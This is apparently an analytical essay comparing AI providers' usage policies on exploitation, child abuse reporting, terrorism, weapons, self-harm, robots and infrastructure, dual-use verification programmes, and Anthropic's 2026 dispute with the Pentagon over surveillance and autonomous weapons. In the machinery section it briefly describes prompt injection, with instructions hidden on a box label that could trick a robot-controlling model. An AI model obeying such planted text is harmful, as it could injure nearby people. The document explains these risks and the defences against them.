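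Rules on exploiting people's vulnerabilities make more difference, because much of that conduct is legal. OpenAI forbids customers to "exploit people's vulnerabilities" and doesn't elaborate. Anthropic forbids practices that exploit people because of their age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", and gives pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection as examples. Anthropic's wording closely follows the European Union's AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that exploit the same three kinds of vulnerability. But the EU ban applies only where a system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and Anthropic sets no such threshold.

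A lender's chatbot might press expensive but legal loans on people who have just lost their jobs. Anthropic's ban on predatory lending very likely covers this, although the lender has slightly more room to argue than in 2024, when Anthropic named payday loans. OpenAI's rule probably covers it too, as does Meta's ban on "unlawful or harmful conduct" in providing credit, though less obviously. Google and SpaceXSI have no comparable clause, so they would have to show that the lender deceived its customers or broke the law, or rely on their general wording about harm.

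### Who must report child abuse material

Three of the five providers promise in their policies to report CSAM. OpenAI and SpaceXSI report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Anthropic reports it to unnamed "relevant authorities". SpaceXSI's promise covers only suspected material, while OpenAI's also covers other child sexual abuse conduct. Anthropic's also covers activity that helps people produce or spread the material, and cases where a child may be at imminent risk. In 2024 Anthropic promised to report "where appropriate", but it has since dropped that qualification.

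Google makes no such promise in its policy, but American law requires it and other online services to report apparent CSAM to the National Center once they know of it, though they don't have to search for it. The promises in the other policies therefore mainly warn users about reports the companies would have to make anyway.

Meta instead makes users responsible for reporting. Its Llama policy has prohibited "failure to report Child Sexual Abuse Material" since the Llama 2 version of 2023. A practical reason is that Meta can't monitor downloaded models, as its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms, so it has nothing to report unless somebody tells it.

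Suppose a small company runs a chat app on Llama 4, and a moderator finds that a customer has uploaded a picture of child abuse. The moderator deletes the picture and closes the account but tells nobody. Llama's policy forbids failing to report the picture, so the company could lose its licence to use the model. The policies for Claude and OpenAI's models have no separate rule against failing to report, though a company using those models might still be breaking the law.

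The clause is loosely drafted. Meta doesn't specify who should receive the report or how soon, and the only contacts in the policy are Meta's own, for bugs, risky outputs and breaches of the licence. Meta also lists failure to report as an example of "illegal or unlawful activity", so on a narrow reading it is a breach only where the law already requires a report. American federal law places that duty on online services and generally not on private individuals. A hobbyist running Llama at home would therefore have to report on a wide reading of the clause, but might not on the narrow one.

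### Terrorism, violence and hate

The five providers ban terrorism and violence in quite different terms.

| Provider | Terrorism | Violence | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Incite, facilitate, or promote"; "material support" | "Facilitate or promote any act of violence or intimidation" | "hateful behavior"; discrimination |
| OpenAI | "terrorism or violence" | The same phrase; also threats and intimidation | "hate-based violence" |
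| Google | "Facilitates violent extremism or terrorism" | "Violence or the incitement of violence" | "Hatred or hate speech" |
| Meta | "Violence or terrorism", with eight verbs from "engage in" to "further" | "content intended to incite or promote violence" | Not named; bans harassment and discrimination |
| SpaceXSI | "pro-terrorist activities" | "Critically harming or promoting critically harming human life" | Not named |

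The verbs in a ban determine how much speech it covers in addition to acts. To incite violence is to urge people to commit it. In the United States, the government may punish such speech only if it aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Private companies can forbid more, and none of the five providers limits its ban to imminent violence. To promote violence is to encourage or praise it, so a poster that celebrates a massacre may promote violence without urging anyone to act. To facilitate violence is to make it easier. Someone who works out for an attacker when a building's guards change shift facilitates the attack, whatever they think of the cause.

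Material support means help to an organisation or a person, such as money, equipment or a service like building a website. It need not contribute to any particular attack. ConductAtlas's *Anthropic Usage Policy* connects Anthropic's phrase with American terrorism statutes, under which the term is very broad. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups even in how to petition the United Nations peacefully. If Anthropic means the same thing, a volunteer who used Claude to help such a group draft a peace petition would break the policy. Anthropic doesn't define the term, and its clause covers anyone "associated with" violent extremism, not only groups on a government list.

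In 2024 Anthropic instead forbade users to "depict support" for such groups, which covered a great deal of journalism and fiction. The present wording targets giving help, not describing it. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* quotes older text that already includes "material support", so Anthropic made this change before its 2026 revision.

Google's rule on terrorism uses only the verb "facilitates". A eulogy for a dead bomber that urges nobody to follow him would probably count as promoting terrorism under Anthropic's rule and as "pro-terrorist" under SpaceXSI's. It is harder to say whether the eulogy would break Google's rule, because that depends on whether the reader thinks praise helps a group recruit. OpenAI forbids people to use its services "for" terrorism or violence, which focuses on the user's purpose. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes enforcement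 in a similar way, stating that the company acts, for instance by revoking access, when it detects someone trying to "potentially plan or carry out violence".

SpaceXSI's phrase "critically harming" is not an established legal term, but it suggests life-threatening injuries, which would leave out a plan to break someone's arm. This omission hardly matters, because the plan is a crime and SpaceXSI also tells users not to harm people. The threshold matters more for speech. An essay in favour of punching political opponents promotes violence that is unlikely to kill, so it falls under Anthropic's ban on promoting "any act of violence" but arguably not under SpaceXSI's clause. Anthropic's wording, however, is too broad, since it literally covers a poster for a boxing match.

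None of the providers defines terrorism in its policy, although governments disagree about who is a terrorist. The United States kept Nelson Mandela's party, the African National Congress, on a terrorism watch list until 2008, fourteen years after it came to power in South Africa. A provider that doesn't say whose list it follows has to judge such groups for itself.

The providers differ most on hate. Only Google bans "hate speech" by name, and it also bans "the insulting of others", so writing an insulting poem about a colleague breaks its rules. Anthropic bans discrimination based on protected attributes and the promotion of hateful behaviour. It now names caste and disability among those attributes, but has removed the open-ended phrase "any other identifying trait". OpenAI mentions hate only as a motive for violence.

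Google clearly bans a pamphlet arguing that an ethnic group is inferior, even if it threatens no one, and Anthropic almost certainly does too. To ban it, Meta would have to treat it as abuse of a group, and SpaceXSI as a "harmful, or abusive" activity. OpenAI's list has no obvious entry for it. The general bans on illegal activity could cover the pamphlet in Germany, where it may be a crime, but not in the United States, where the Constitution protects it.

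### A novelist and a moderation team

A novelist wants a recruitment speech for an invented terrorist group. A social network's moderation team wants several hundred sample posts in the style of real groups, to train a filter that catches such posts. Both need convincing propaganda but don't want it to lead to violence.

The novelist probably complies with all five policies, but only Google states an exception that fits, under which it may allow otherwise forbidden content because of "artistic considerations". Of the other four policies, Meta's comes closest to deciding the case, because it bans content "intended to incite or promote violence" and a novelist who wants readers to understand a character intends neither. OpenAI's rule also seems to allow the speech, since the novelist isn't using the model "for" terrorism. SpaceXSI's ban on "pro-terrorist activities" could describe the speech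 itself, though not the novelist's reason for writing it, and the company's policy has no exception for fiction.

Anthropic's policy is the most detailed of the five but doesn't settle the question. The speech gives nobody material support, because the group doesn't exist. The word "promote" is harder to apply, because a speech good enough for the novel might also work on real recruits. Anthropic's exception for clearly disclosed fiction belongs to its rule on impersonation, so a strict reader could infer that fiction gets no exemption elsewhere. A lenient reader could reply that Anthropic mentions "fictional settings" when it wants to ban fiction, as it does for sexualised minors, and doesn't mention them in the section on violence. Both readings are reasonable, and whoever reviews the case has to choose between them.

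Inventing the group's name doesn't by itself make the speech harmless. If the group preaches white supremacy in the language of existing movements, a real recruiter could use the speech after changing a few words, whereas a speech about fighting an imaginary empire over an imaginary river is almost useless outside the novel. That difference should count for more than whether the group exists, but none of the five policies mentions it.

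A novelist who complies with the policy may still get a refusal, because separate rules govern how the model responds. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such rules, cites avoiding extremist content as one of the explicit safety constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec. In that year's Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to follow instructions except in certain categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as is safe. However, OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to distinguish fictional and historical discussion of violence from dangerous discussion. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, relies more on the model's judgement where its instructions don't address a situation. This change may help the novelist, but it makes the model's response harder to predict.

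OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* discusses a case very like the moderation team's, in which a security company wants phishing emails to train classifiers (models that sort content into categories). The classifiers would protect the company's customers, but a scammer could use the same emails to steal from people. OpenAI's usage policies have no exception for this kind of work, though the team could ask for one as an approved partner. Google's exceptions for scientific work and for substantial public benefit fit the team well. Anthropic says it doesn't prohibit content moderation, but that statement applies only to its section on surveillance and censorship.

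Unlike the novelist, the team is also training an AI model, the filter, and several providers restrict the use of their outputs to train other models. Anthropic forbids customers to "use outputs to train an AI model" without its prior authorisation, so the team would need permission to train its filter on the posts, whatever their subject.

OpenAI's ban on training substitutes for its own products might cover a moderation team's in-house filter, because OpenAI also supplies developers with moderation tools that the filter could replace. The policy allows exceptions in a customer's contract. OpenAI's 2023 business terms, for example, let customers train classifiers on its outputs if they didn't distribute them, so it makes sense for a team to check its own agreement first.

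SpaceXSI forbids using outputs to develop "machine learning models or any products or services that compete with SpaceXSI". The filter is probably allowed if "that compete" applies to the models as well as the products and services. Otherwise, SpaceXSI bans using outputs to train any model. Google's one-page policy has no rule on training, but the team would still have to check the separate terms for Google's APIs.

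Meta gives the team the clearest permission. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed developers to train other models on Llama's outputs if they give the required credit. A developer who distributes the new model must begin its name with "Llama", but a filter used only inside the company can have any name. Meta's policy should also allow the posts, because the team doesn't intend them to incite or promote violence. If the team is unsure, it can write to Meta, which considers requests to allow prohibited uses case by case.

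Anthropic could remove most of the doubt in both cases by adding an exclusion to its section on violence, like the one it already has for authorised security research. Recruiters can already pretend to be novelists, and a written exclusion could include conditions that are harder to fake. For instance, Anthropic could require moderation teams to apply through a verified company account, and could exempt fiction only when the speech would be useless to a real movement.

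## Bans on physical harm: weapons, self-harm, machines and infrastructure

Meta covers physical harm with one general rule in its Llama 4 policy. It forbids people to engage in, promote or help plan activities "that present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals", and lists six areas as examples:

- military, nuclear and espionage work, and materials covered by American laws on arms exports and on biological and chemical weapons
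- guns and illegal weapons
- illegal drugs and controlled substances
- the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery
- self-harm and harm to others, including eating disorders
- content intended to incite or promote violence

Meta's list covers both encouraging self-harm, which nobody has a good reason to do, and operating heavy machinery, which is ordinary work for most people who do it. Meta bans uses "related to" each area but doesn't say how strictly to read that. On a strict reading, a railway couldn't use Llama to help run its trains, however carefully it did so. The areas may instead be only examples of the general rule, in which case the railway would break it only if its use of the model could get someone hurt.

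A provider can ban a harmful purpose, as OpenAI does when it forbids people to promote suicide. This doesn't restrict other users, but the provider has to work out what each user intends. Banning a whole field, as Meta does with heavy machinery if its policy is read strictly, avoids that problem and may suit a company that can't monitor its models, but it also excludes careful operators. Anthropic now lets customers connect its models to dangerous machines on certain conditions, such as having a person who can stop the machines. Careful operators can meet those conditions, but Anthropic mostly has to take customers' word that they do, because it can see what passes through its model but not what happens on the factory floor.

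### Weapons

The providers' weapons clauses differ more on conventional weapons, which many people can legally own or make, than on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| Provider | Conventional weapons | CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Design, production, modification and testing; targeting software; arming drones; illegal trade | Work from design to planned deployment, including precursors |
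| OpenAI | "Development, procurement, or use" | The same phrase |
| Meta | "Guns and illegal weapons"; military uses | Materials covered by American weapons laws; nuclear applications |
| SpaceXSI | No named ban | Developing biological or chemical weapons or "weapons of mass destruction" |
| Google | No named ban | No named ban |

Google's omission makes little difference for nerve gas, because Google forbids content that facilitates illegal activity. Google also has separate rules for what its model produces. A 2024 version of its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* lists guides for building weapons among the outputs the Gemini chatbot should avoid.

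Suppose a licensed American gunsmith wants help redesigning the stock of a hunting rifle. Anthropic forbids users to modify or design weapons and makes no exception for licence holders. OpenAI's ban on weapons development probably covers the work too. Meta lists "guns" separately from "illegal weapons", which suggests that its ban covers legal guns too. SpaceXSI has no rule against the redesign if the gunsmith follows the regulations, and Google's policy doesn't clearly forbid it either.

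Anthropic bans only illegal purchases of weapons, so a hunter who wants to buy a finished rifle can ask Claude to compare models. OpenAI bans weapons "procurement, or use" without mentioning legality. Read literally, the ban covers advice on choosing a rifle or adjusting its sights, though OpenAI probably didn't have hunters in mind.

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" in SpaceXSI's policy is also ambiguous, because SpaceXSI doesn't define it. In arms control it usually means nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. American criminal law also includes ordinary bombs and grenades, so prosecutors could charge the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction for a pressure-cooker bomb. Under the narrower meaning, the policy's weapons clause doesn't cover grenades, though its general bans on crime and on critically harming people would still apply to most users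 who wanted to build one.

Anthropic's more detailed wording has the opposite problem, because read literally, it covers some legitimate work. It forbids users to "plan the deployment of" explosive devices or to acquire their precursors. A quarry engineer who has Claude lay out next week's blasting is planning such a deployment, and a farmer who has it order ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which is also an ingredient of explosives, is arguably acquiring a precursor. Anthropic probably doesn't mean to stop either of them, since the section's heading is about developing weapons.

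### How Anthropic's weapons rule grew

In June 2024 Anthropic's policy had a single item on weapons, in a section that also covered illegal drugs and human trafficking. Users could not make, alter, design, advertise or supply weapons, explosives, hazardous substances or anything else intended to hurt or kill people. The item didn't mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

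The next version, which Anthropic announced in August 2025, did. By spring 2026, according to the weapons clause quoted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic also banned developing ways to deliver weapons, evading controls on buying them, and developing high-yield explosives or CBRN weapons. The last ban covered modifications that would help a weapon evade detection or medical treatment.

Anthropic explained the 2025 changes on cybersecurity, politics and high-risk uses in its announcement, but gave no reason for the new wording on weapons. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* described the revision alongside the company's technical protections against CBRN misuse, and the two are probably connected. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stronger protections designed for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific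 education obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on some test tasks that stood in for weapons work. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give that much help, but could no longer rule this out.

The version in force since November 2026 covers much more of the technology around a weapon. Anthropic now forbids users to write software for targeting or fire control, or to mount weapons on drones and vehicles. A programmer who writes the tracking code for a gun turret clearly breaks this rule, but in 2024 could have argued that the code wasn't a weapon. Anthropic also replaced "high-yield explosives" with explosive devices in general, so the clause now covers a pipe bomb. This time the company explained the changes, but only in general terms, saying it had seen new kinds of misuse in weapons development.

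The rule has also loosened in one respect. The 2024 text, under a heading about "illegal or highly regulated" goods, forbade marketing and distributing weapons even when the sale was legal. Anthropic now bans only illegal sales and transfers, so a gun shop can use Claude to write its catalogue. Armed forces can negotiate their own terms.

### Self-harm and eating disorders

People who break a rule on self-harm are often the people the rule is meant to protect. Anthropic forbids, for example, "soliciting methods", so a suicidal person who asks Claude for a method breaks the policy and could in principle lose the account. SpaceXSI forbids people to critically harm human life, "yours or anyone else's", so a suicide attempt is itself a violation if the person used Grok to plan it. OpenAI bans the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide and self-harm, which better describes someone who encourages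 others than someone who is suicidal.

A penalty makes sense for someone who runs a website urging teenagers to starve themselves, but it seems unlikely to benefit someone in distress, who needs a careful answer from the model and a way to reach help. None of the five providers' policies explicitly separates the two cases, so the outcome depends on the reviewers' discretion.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta name eating disorders, while Google and SpaceXSI don't. The omission probably matters little for Google, which bans content that facilitates self-harm and whose Gemini guidelines treat eating disorders as a form of it. SpaceXSI's omission leaves a larger gap because its threshold is critical harm. Anorexia can kill, so advice on starving oneself may well count as critical harm, but advice on hiding bulimia from one's parents or encouragement to make shallow cuts is harder to fit under the clause.

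A charity might want to build a support app for people recovering from anorexia. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid only promoting or facilitating eating disorders, and the app would do neither. Meta's ban on uses "related to" eating disorders would literally cover the app, though the charity could argue that helping people recover doesn't present a risk of bodily harm. If the app recommended treatment for a particular patient, Anthropic's separate conditions for medical advice would apply.

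Anthropic has also rewritten its rule on body image. The 2024 version listed "using the model to critique anyone's body shape or size" as an example of a banned use, which ruled out frank comments for a bodybuilder before a competition. The current rule bans content that promotes "harmful idealization" of a body type. It still mentions critiquing bodies, but the bodybuilder can now argue that the comments don't idealise any body type.

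No provider's policy mentions assisted dying, which is legal under certain conditions in countries including Canada and the Netherlands. A Canadian nurse who drafts a leaflet on the procedure could be facilitating suicide under a literal reading of several policies. Google's exception for educational material would cover the leaflet, but the nurse would have to trust the other providers to interpret their rules sensibly.

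### Attacking infrastructure and running it

Critical infrastructure consists of systems such as power grids and waterworks, whose failure could endanger many people. Anthropic forbids users to help destroy or disrupt it. Since 2024, the company has added medical devices and emergency services to its examples and widened "air traffic control" to transportation systems in general. It also forbids interfering with the operation of military bases. Read literally, this rule covers a peace group that uses Claude to organise a blockade at a base's gates.

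The other providers use more general language. Google bans disrupting other people's infrastructure, OpenAI bans destroying or breaching someone else's system or property, SpaceXSI bans hacking and destroying property, and Meta bans interfering with the proper working of a computer system. Someone who used a model to shut down a city's water supply would break all five policies.

The providers disagree more about use by the people who run infrastructure. Suppose a water company wants a model to adjust the chlorine dose as the quality of the incoming water changes. Meta lists operating critical infrastructure among the dangerous activities it prohibits, so on a strict reading the company can't use Llama for this. OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes actions in critical infrastructure. Anthropic allows the dosing if the equipment meets its safety conditions.

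SpaceXSI and Google both have rules on automated decisions, but neither company seems to have written them with pumps in mind. SpaceXSI forbids "high-stakes automated decisions that affect a person's safety". That wording seems to cover the chlorine, but the examples are decisions about a particular person, such as whether to grant a loan. Google's rule concerns harm to "individual rights" and gives similar examples.

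### Anthropic's conditions for machines

Anthropic introduced its rules for "High-risk Physical Actions" in the 2026 policy. They apply when hardware acts on a model's output without human approval and could do one of six things:

1. Move through a space where people may be, as a car, drone or mobile robot does.
2. Apply enough force to strike, crush or pin someone, or drop a load on them.
3. Control dangerous heat, pressure, electricity, radiation or materials.
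4. Act on a person's body, for example by adjusting a drug dose.
5. Control safety systems such as alarms, emergency shutoffs and locks that could trap someone.
6. Run an industrial process in which a fault could injure workers or the public.

The last kind includes indirect harm. A model that controls the oven in a ready-meal factory could poison customers by undercooking the chicken, even if it never endangers anyone in the building.

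Anthropic says that before connecting such equipment, users should work out what could go wrong, who could be hurt and how much control they would keep. It mentions prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. For a machine, that material could be a label on a box.

The operator must then provide a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. Anthropic doesn't require this person to approve each action or be in the same building, and it doesn't limit how many machines they may supervise. One technician watching forty machines on camera feeds could technically meet the requirement, but might not notice a problem in time to stop it.

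When that person intervenes, or when the connection to Anthropic's services fails, the equipment must stop or hold a safe state. The right choice depends on the machine. A conveyor can stop, but a crane that cuts all its power might drop its load, so it has to keep holding the load.

Finally, the equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output, must enforce any safety limits, such as those on speed, force, temperature or dose. Writing "never exceed this speed" in the model's instructions would not be enough. This condition is the most valuable because it still works when the model is wrong and nobody is paying attention. If someone tricks the model into ordering a dangerous speed, the controller blocks the command.

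Anthropic excludes household devices that stay within the manufacturer's limits and could cause no more than discomfort or inconvenience, equipment that the model only monitors, and enclosed laboratory instruments that handle harmless materials. It also excludes plans and code that a qualified person reviews before a machine carries them out. For example, a qualified engineer can have Claude write a cutting program for a lathe and, after checking it, run it without meeting the other conditions. These rules apply in addition to the law on machinery and workplace safety.

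On 27 August 2026, six weeks before publishing these rules, Anthropic released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, which Fortune (2026) called the company's first foray into physical AI. The standard lets models operate laboratory and factory equipment through a driver, software that translates their commands for the device. Anthropic says the driver produces a file for the model that lists what the device can do and which safety limits will be enforced. If the model can't change those limits, this setup could help an operator meet the policy's condition on independent controls. But users can describe their equipment to the driver by chatting with an AI agent, so they should check that the agent has recorded the description correctly.

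The early trials help explain why the company wanted both supervision and fixed limits. QuEra, which builds quantum computers, had an agent develop a controller that restored a laser to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. At the biotechnology company Genentech, however, researchers had to explain to Claude that errors in a protein experiment came from foam in the samples, not a software bug. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude learns about the physical world through text and images, and that its physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

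### A robot arm in a warehouse

A warehouse might use a robot arm to move heavy boxes from pallets to a conveyor while people work nearby. A model chooses each movement from camera images, and no human approves it first.

Meta's policy is the least favourable to the warehouse, because an arm that can lift such boxes is probably "heavy machinery". On the strict reading, the company can't use Llama 4 even with a fence around the arm. On the lenient reading, it could argue that the fence removes most of the danger. The company would have a better case under either reading if the arm sorted paperbacks, since few people would call such an arm heavy.

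Anthropic allows the robot arm only under certain conditions, because the arm could strike someone or drop a box on them. A trained supervisor must be able to see the arm and press a stop button. Its brakes must hold the box if the internet connection fails, and its own controller must limit its speed, force and reach. The warehouse could avoid these conditions by having a qualified person review every movement in advance, but that would defeat the purpose of using a model that reacts to whatever comes off the lorry.

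It is less clear whether Anthropic's rule applies to a robot in a locked cage. The rule covers machinery capable of hitting "a person nearby", and nobody is nearby while the cage is shut. But its exclusions don't mention cages, and a technician sometimes has to go in. Meeting the conditions anyway is sensible and should take little extra work, since industrial robots normally come with emergency stops and speed limits.

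OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review, including actions that materially affect a person's safety. A robot arm swinging near warehouse workers could well qualify, because OpenAI's list of sensitive areas is open-ended, though warehouses aren't among its examples. If it does, the company using the arm has to find out what OpenAI means by "review". Nobody can check each movement of an arm that moves every few seconds. Having a supervisor with a stop button may or may not be enough, since watching an action isn't quite the same as reviewing it.

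OpenAI's list does include "product safety components", which could cover the light barrier that halts the arm when somebody steps too close. If the model controlled the barrier, a human would have to review its decision to stop the arm, and the arm might hit someone in the meantime. In practice the rule favors leaving the barrier to a simple automatic switch, which is sensible.

SpaceXSI and Google have no clause on machinery, and their rules on automated decisions don't fit the arm or the chlorine pump well. Both tell users in general terms to act safely, so the warehouse can probably use Grok or Gemini if it obeys the law. It would have more freedom under these policies than under the other three, but less guidance. A careful company could follow Anthropic's conditions whichever model it chose, because they are the only ones of the five that an engineer could turn into a checklist.

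### Vaccines, exploits and verified users

Some of the hardest cases involve dual-use work, in which the same knowledge can help or harm people. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that researchers developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with either could look much like a request from someone who wants to harm people, and a skilled attacker would try to make a harmful request look like legitimate research.

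When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, classifiers screened each request and sent almost all biology questions to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help, and the company chose to inconvenience biologists rather than delay the whole release. In August 2026 it narrowed the filter, which cut the number of diverted requests by about 85%. Fable 5 could then explain a person's blood test, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

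A better filter can't fully solve this problem, because two people can send the same words for opposite reasons. Providers have therefore started to check who is asking. By May 2025 Anthropic was exempting some users from its CBRN filters after manually vetting their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and their information security. It now has a Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and approved life scientists get the more permissive Mythos version. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service after reviewing their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards hinder some useful research.

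These programmes relax the safeguards, but the acceptable-use policy can still cover legitimate work. Anthropic forbids users to modify biological agents "to adjust or optimize" their virulence, meaning how severely they make people ill. Scientists adjust virulence when they weaken a virus to make a live vaccine. The same item also mentions environmental persistence, so it may cover a chemist who designs an insecticide to last longer on crops. The heading about weapons suggests that Anthropic doesn't mean to ban either, but the section has no exclusion for medicine or agriculture.

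Its section on computer security does have an exclusion, for testing that the owner of a system has authorised. Even so, a filter may block the work, since it can't easily tell whether the owner agreed. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) deals with this through three levels of access:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations |
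| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Attacking critical systems with permission, such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a security flaw. Confirming that a flaw is real can require much the same skills as exploiting it, so defenders trigger the filters too.

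Higher access levels require more evidence. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm that lacks the usual accreditations can still get Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers, and provides public information about its services and proof of recent work. These requirements are reasonable for an established business but hard for a talented newcomer to meet. Independent researchers, however skilled, can't get beyond Defense Access.

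Anthropic says its usage policy still applies in full to approved users, and some of the programme's own limits are stricter. For instance, the policy's exception for authorised testing covers denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it fails. A bank could read this as permission to test its own website this way. The programme prohibits them at every level, so a bank that joined to get fewer blocks would have to run that test without Claude.

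Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the programme to the checks banks make on their customers. He finds it unclear whether Anthropic wants to prevent harm or to avoid liability when someone uses its models in a breach. It could easily want both, and even a company worried only about lawsuits would want to keep criminals out. As at a bank, a thief who takes over a verified account gets its privileges. Anthropic tries to limit this risk by requiring multi-factor authentication and, for now, access keys that organisations replace at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys, even for Defense Access.

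Verification also gives governments a say in who may use the strongest models. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it offered the model only to a set of American organisations and was coordinating with the US government on wider access. It still reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Caution about who gets help attacking a power grid is reasonable, but a Brazilian electricity company that wants to test its own grid with this level of access must go through a review involving a foreign government, which may have its own interest in the grid's weaknesses.

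## Military and surveillance uses: company limits against "any lawful use"

The providers' public policies rule out most combat uses of their models. Anthropic forbids customers to write targeting software with Claude, and Meta prohibits military work. Yet American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that Claude was used in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Providers allow such work through separate government contracts with looser terms.

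In 2026 those terms led to a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, even where the law allows them.

### Surveillance and police work under the public policies

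Anthropic forbids ordinary customers from tracking people's location, online activity or associations without their consent. The ban also covers data already collected, so a police force can't give Claude last year's camera footage to find out where a suspect went. Its examples of banned uses include facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management". Customers also may not use Claude to infer people's religion or politics from biometric data.

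Anthropic restricts Claude's use in police decisions more than in other decisions that can change someone's life. A landlord may have Claude rank prospective tenants, and an immigration office may have it recommend whether to grant asylum, if they meet the conditions for high-risk uses, such as human review. A detective may not ask Claude which of three suspects to arrest, even with human review, but may use it for legal research, which Anthropic exempts. Deportation to a dangerous country can be far worse than an arrest, but the company doesn't explain why it allows asylum recommendations.

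OpenAI has relied on human review for police work too. OpenAI (2025) barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas including law enforcement, migration and national security. A detective who made the final decision therefore had a better case for using ChatGPT than for using Claude. Google bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, which police rarely have from suspects.

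### How providers began to make exceptions for armies

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses by name. It then removed the phrase in a revision that it described in its changelog as making the policies clearer, but kept its bans on developing weapons and harming people. OpenAI said it wanted to permit projects such as the cybersecurity tools it was working on with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. After the change, an army could also use ChatGPT for logistics or paperwork without breaking a rule against military use.

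Meta kept the military ban in Llama's policy but announced in November 2024 that American national-security agencies and their contractors could use the models anyway. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta's ban covered this work but did not prevent it, although it had restrained the American armed forces until the exception.

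Anthropic's policy allows it to agree to different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" to fit their public mission and legal powers, if it judges that the contract and safeguards limit the harm well enough. For example, the Pentagon's suppliers had agreed to a version that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

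The clause doesn't name any rule that Anthropic will never relax. The company set out its two red lines, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, in its government contracts and public statements, so someone who reads only the public policy can't tell that Anthropic treats these two limits differently from its other rules.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That autumn it began talks with Anthropic about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and asked the company to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two red lines. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

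The Pentagon's main argument is that people who answer to voters should decide how the country fights. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", and accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the later appeal and makes the point more calmly. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

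Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had explained at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. A commander facing a missile attack would have good reason to object to that. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which made him doubt that the software would keep working when the Pentagon needed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

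Anthropic published its refusal on 26 February 2026. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He gave a different reason for each red line. He argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that where it is legal, it is legal only because the law hasn't kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and powerful AI could combine those scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life.

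He objected to fully autonomous weapons because, he said, current models weren't reliable enough and the safeguards such weapons would need didn't exist. He defined them as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" in selecting and attacking targets, and wrote that they might one day prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. His objection to these weapons should weaken as models improve, while his objection to surveillance should grow stronger, because a better model can find out more from the same records.

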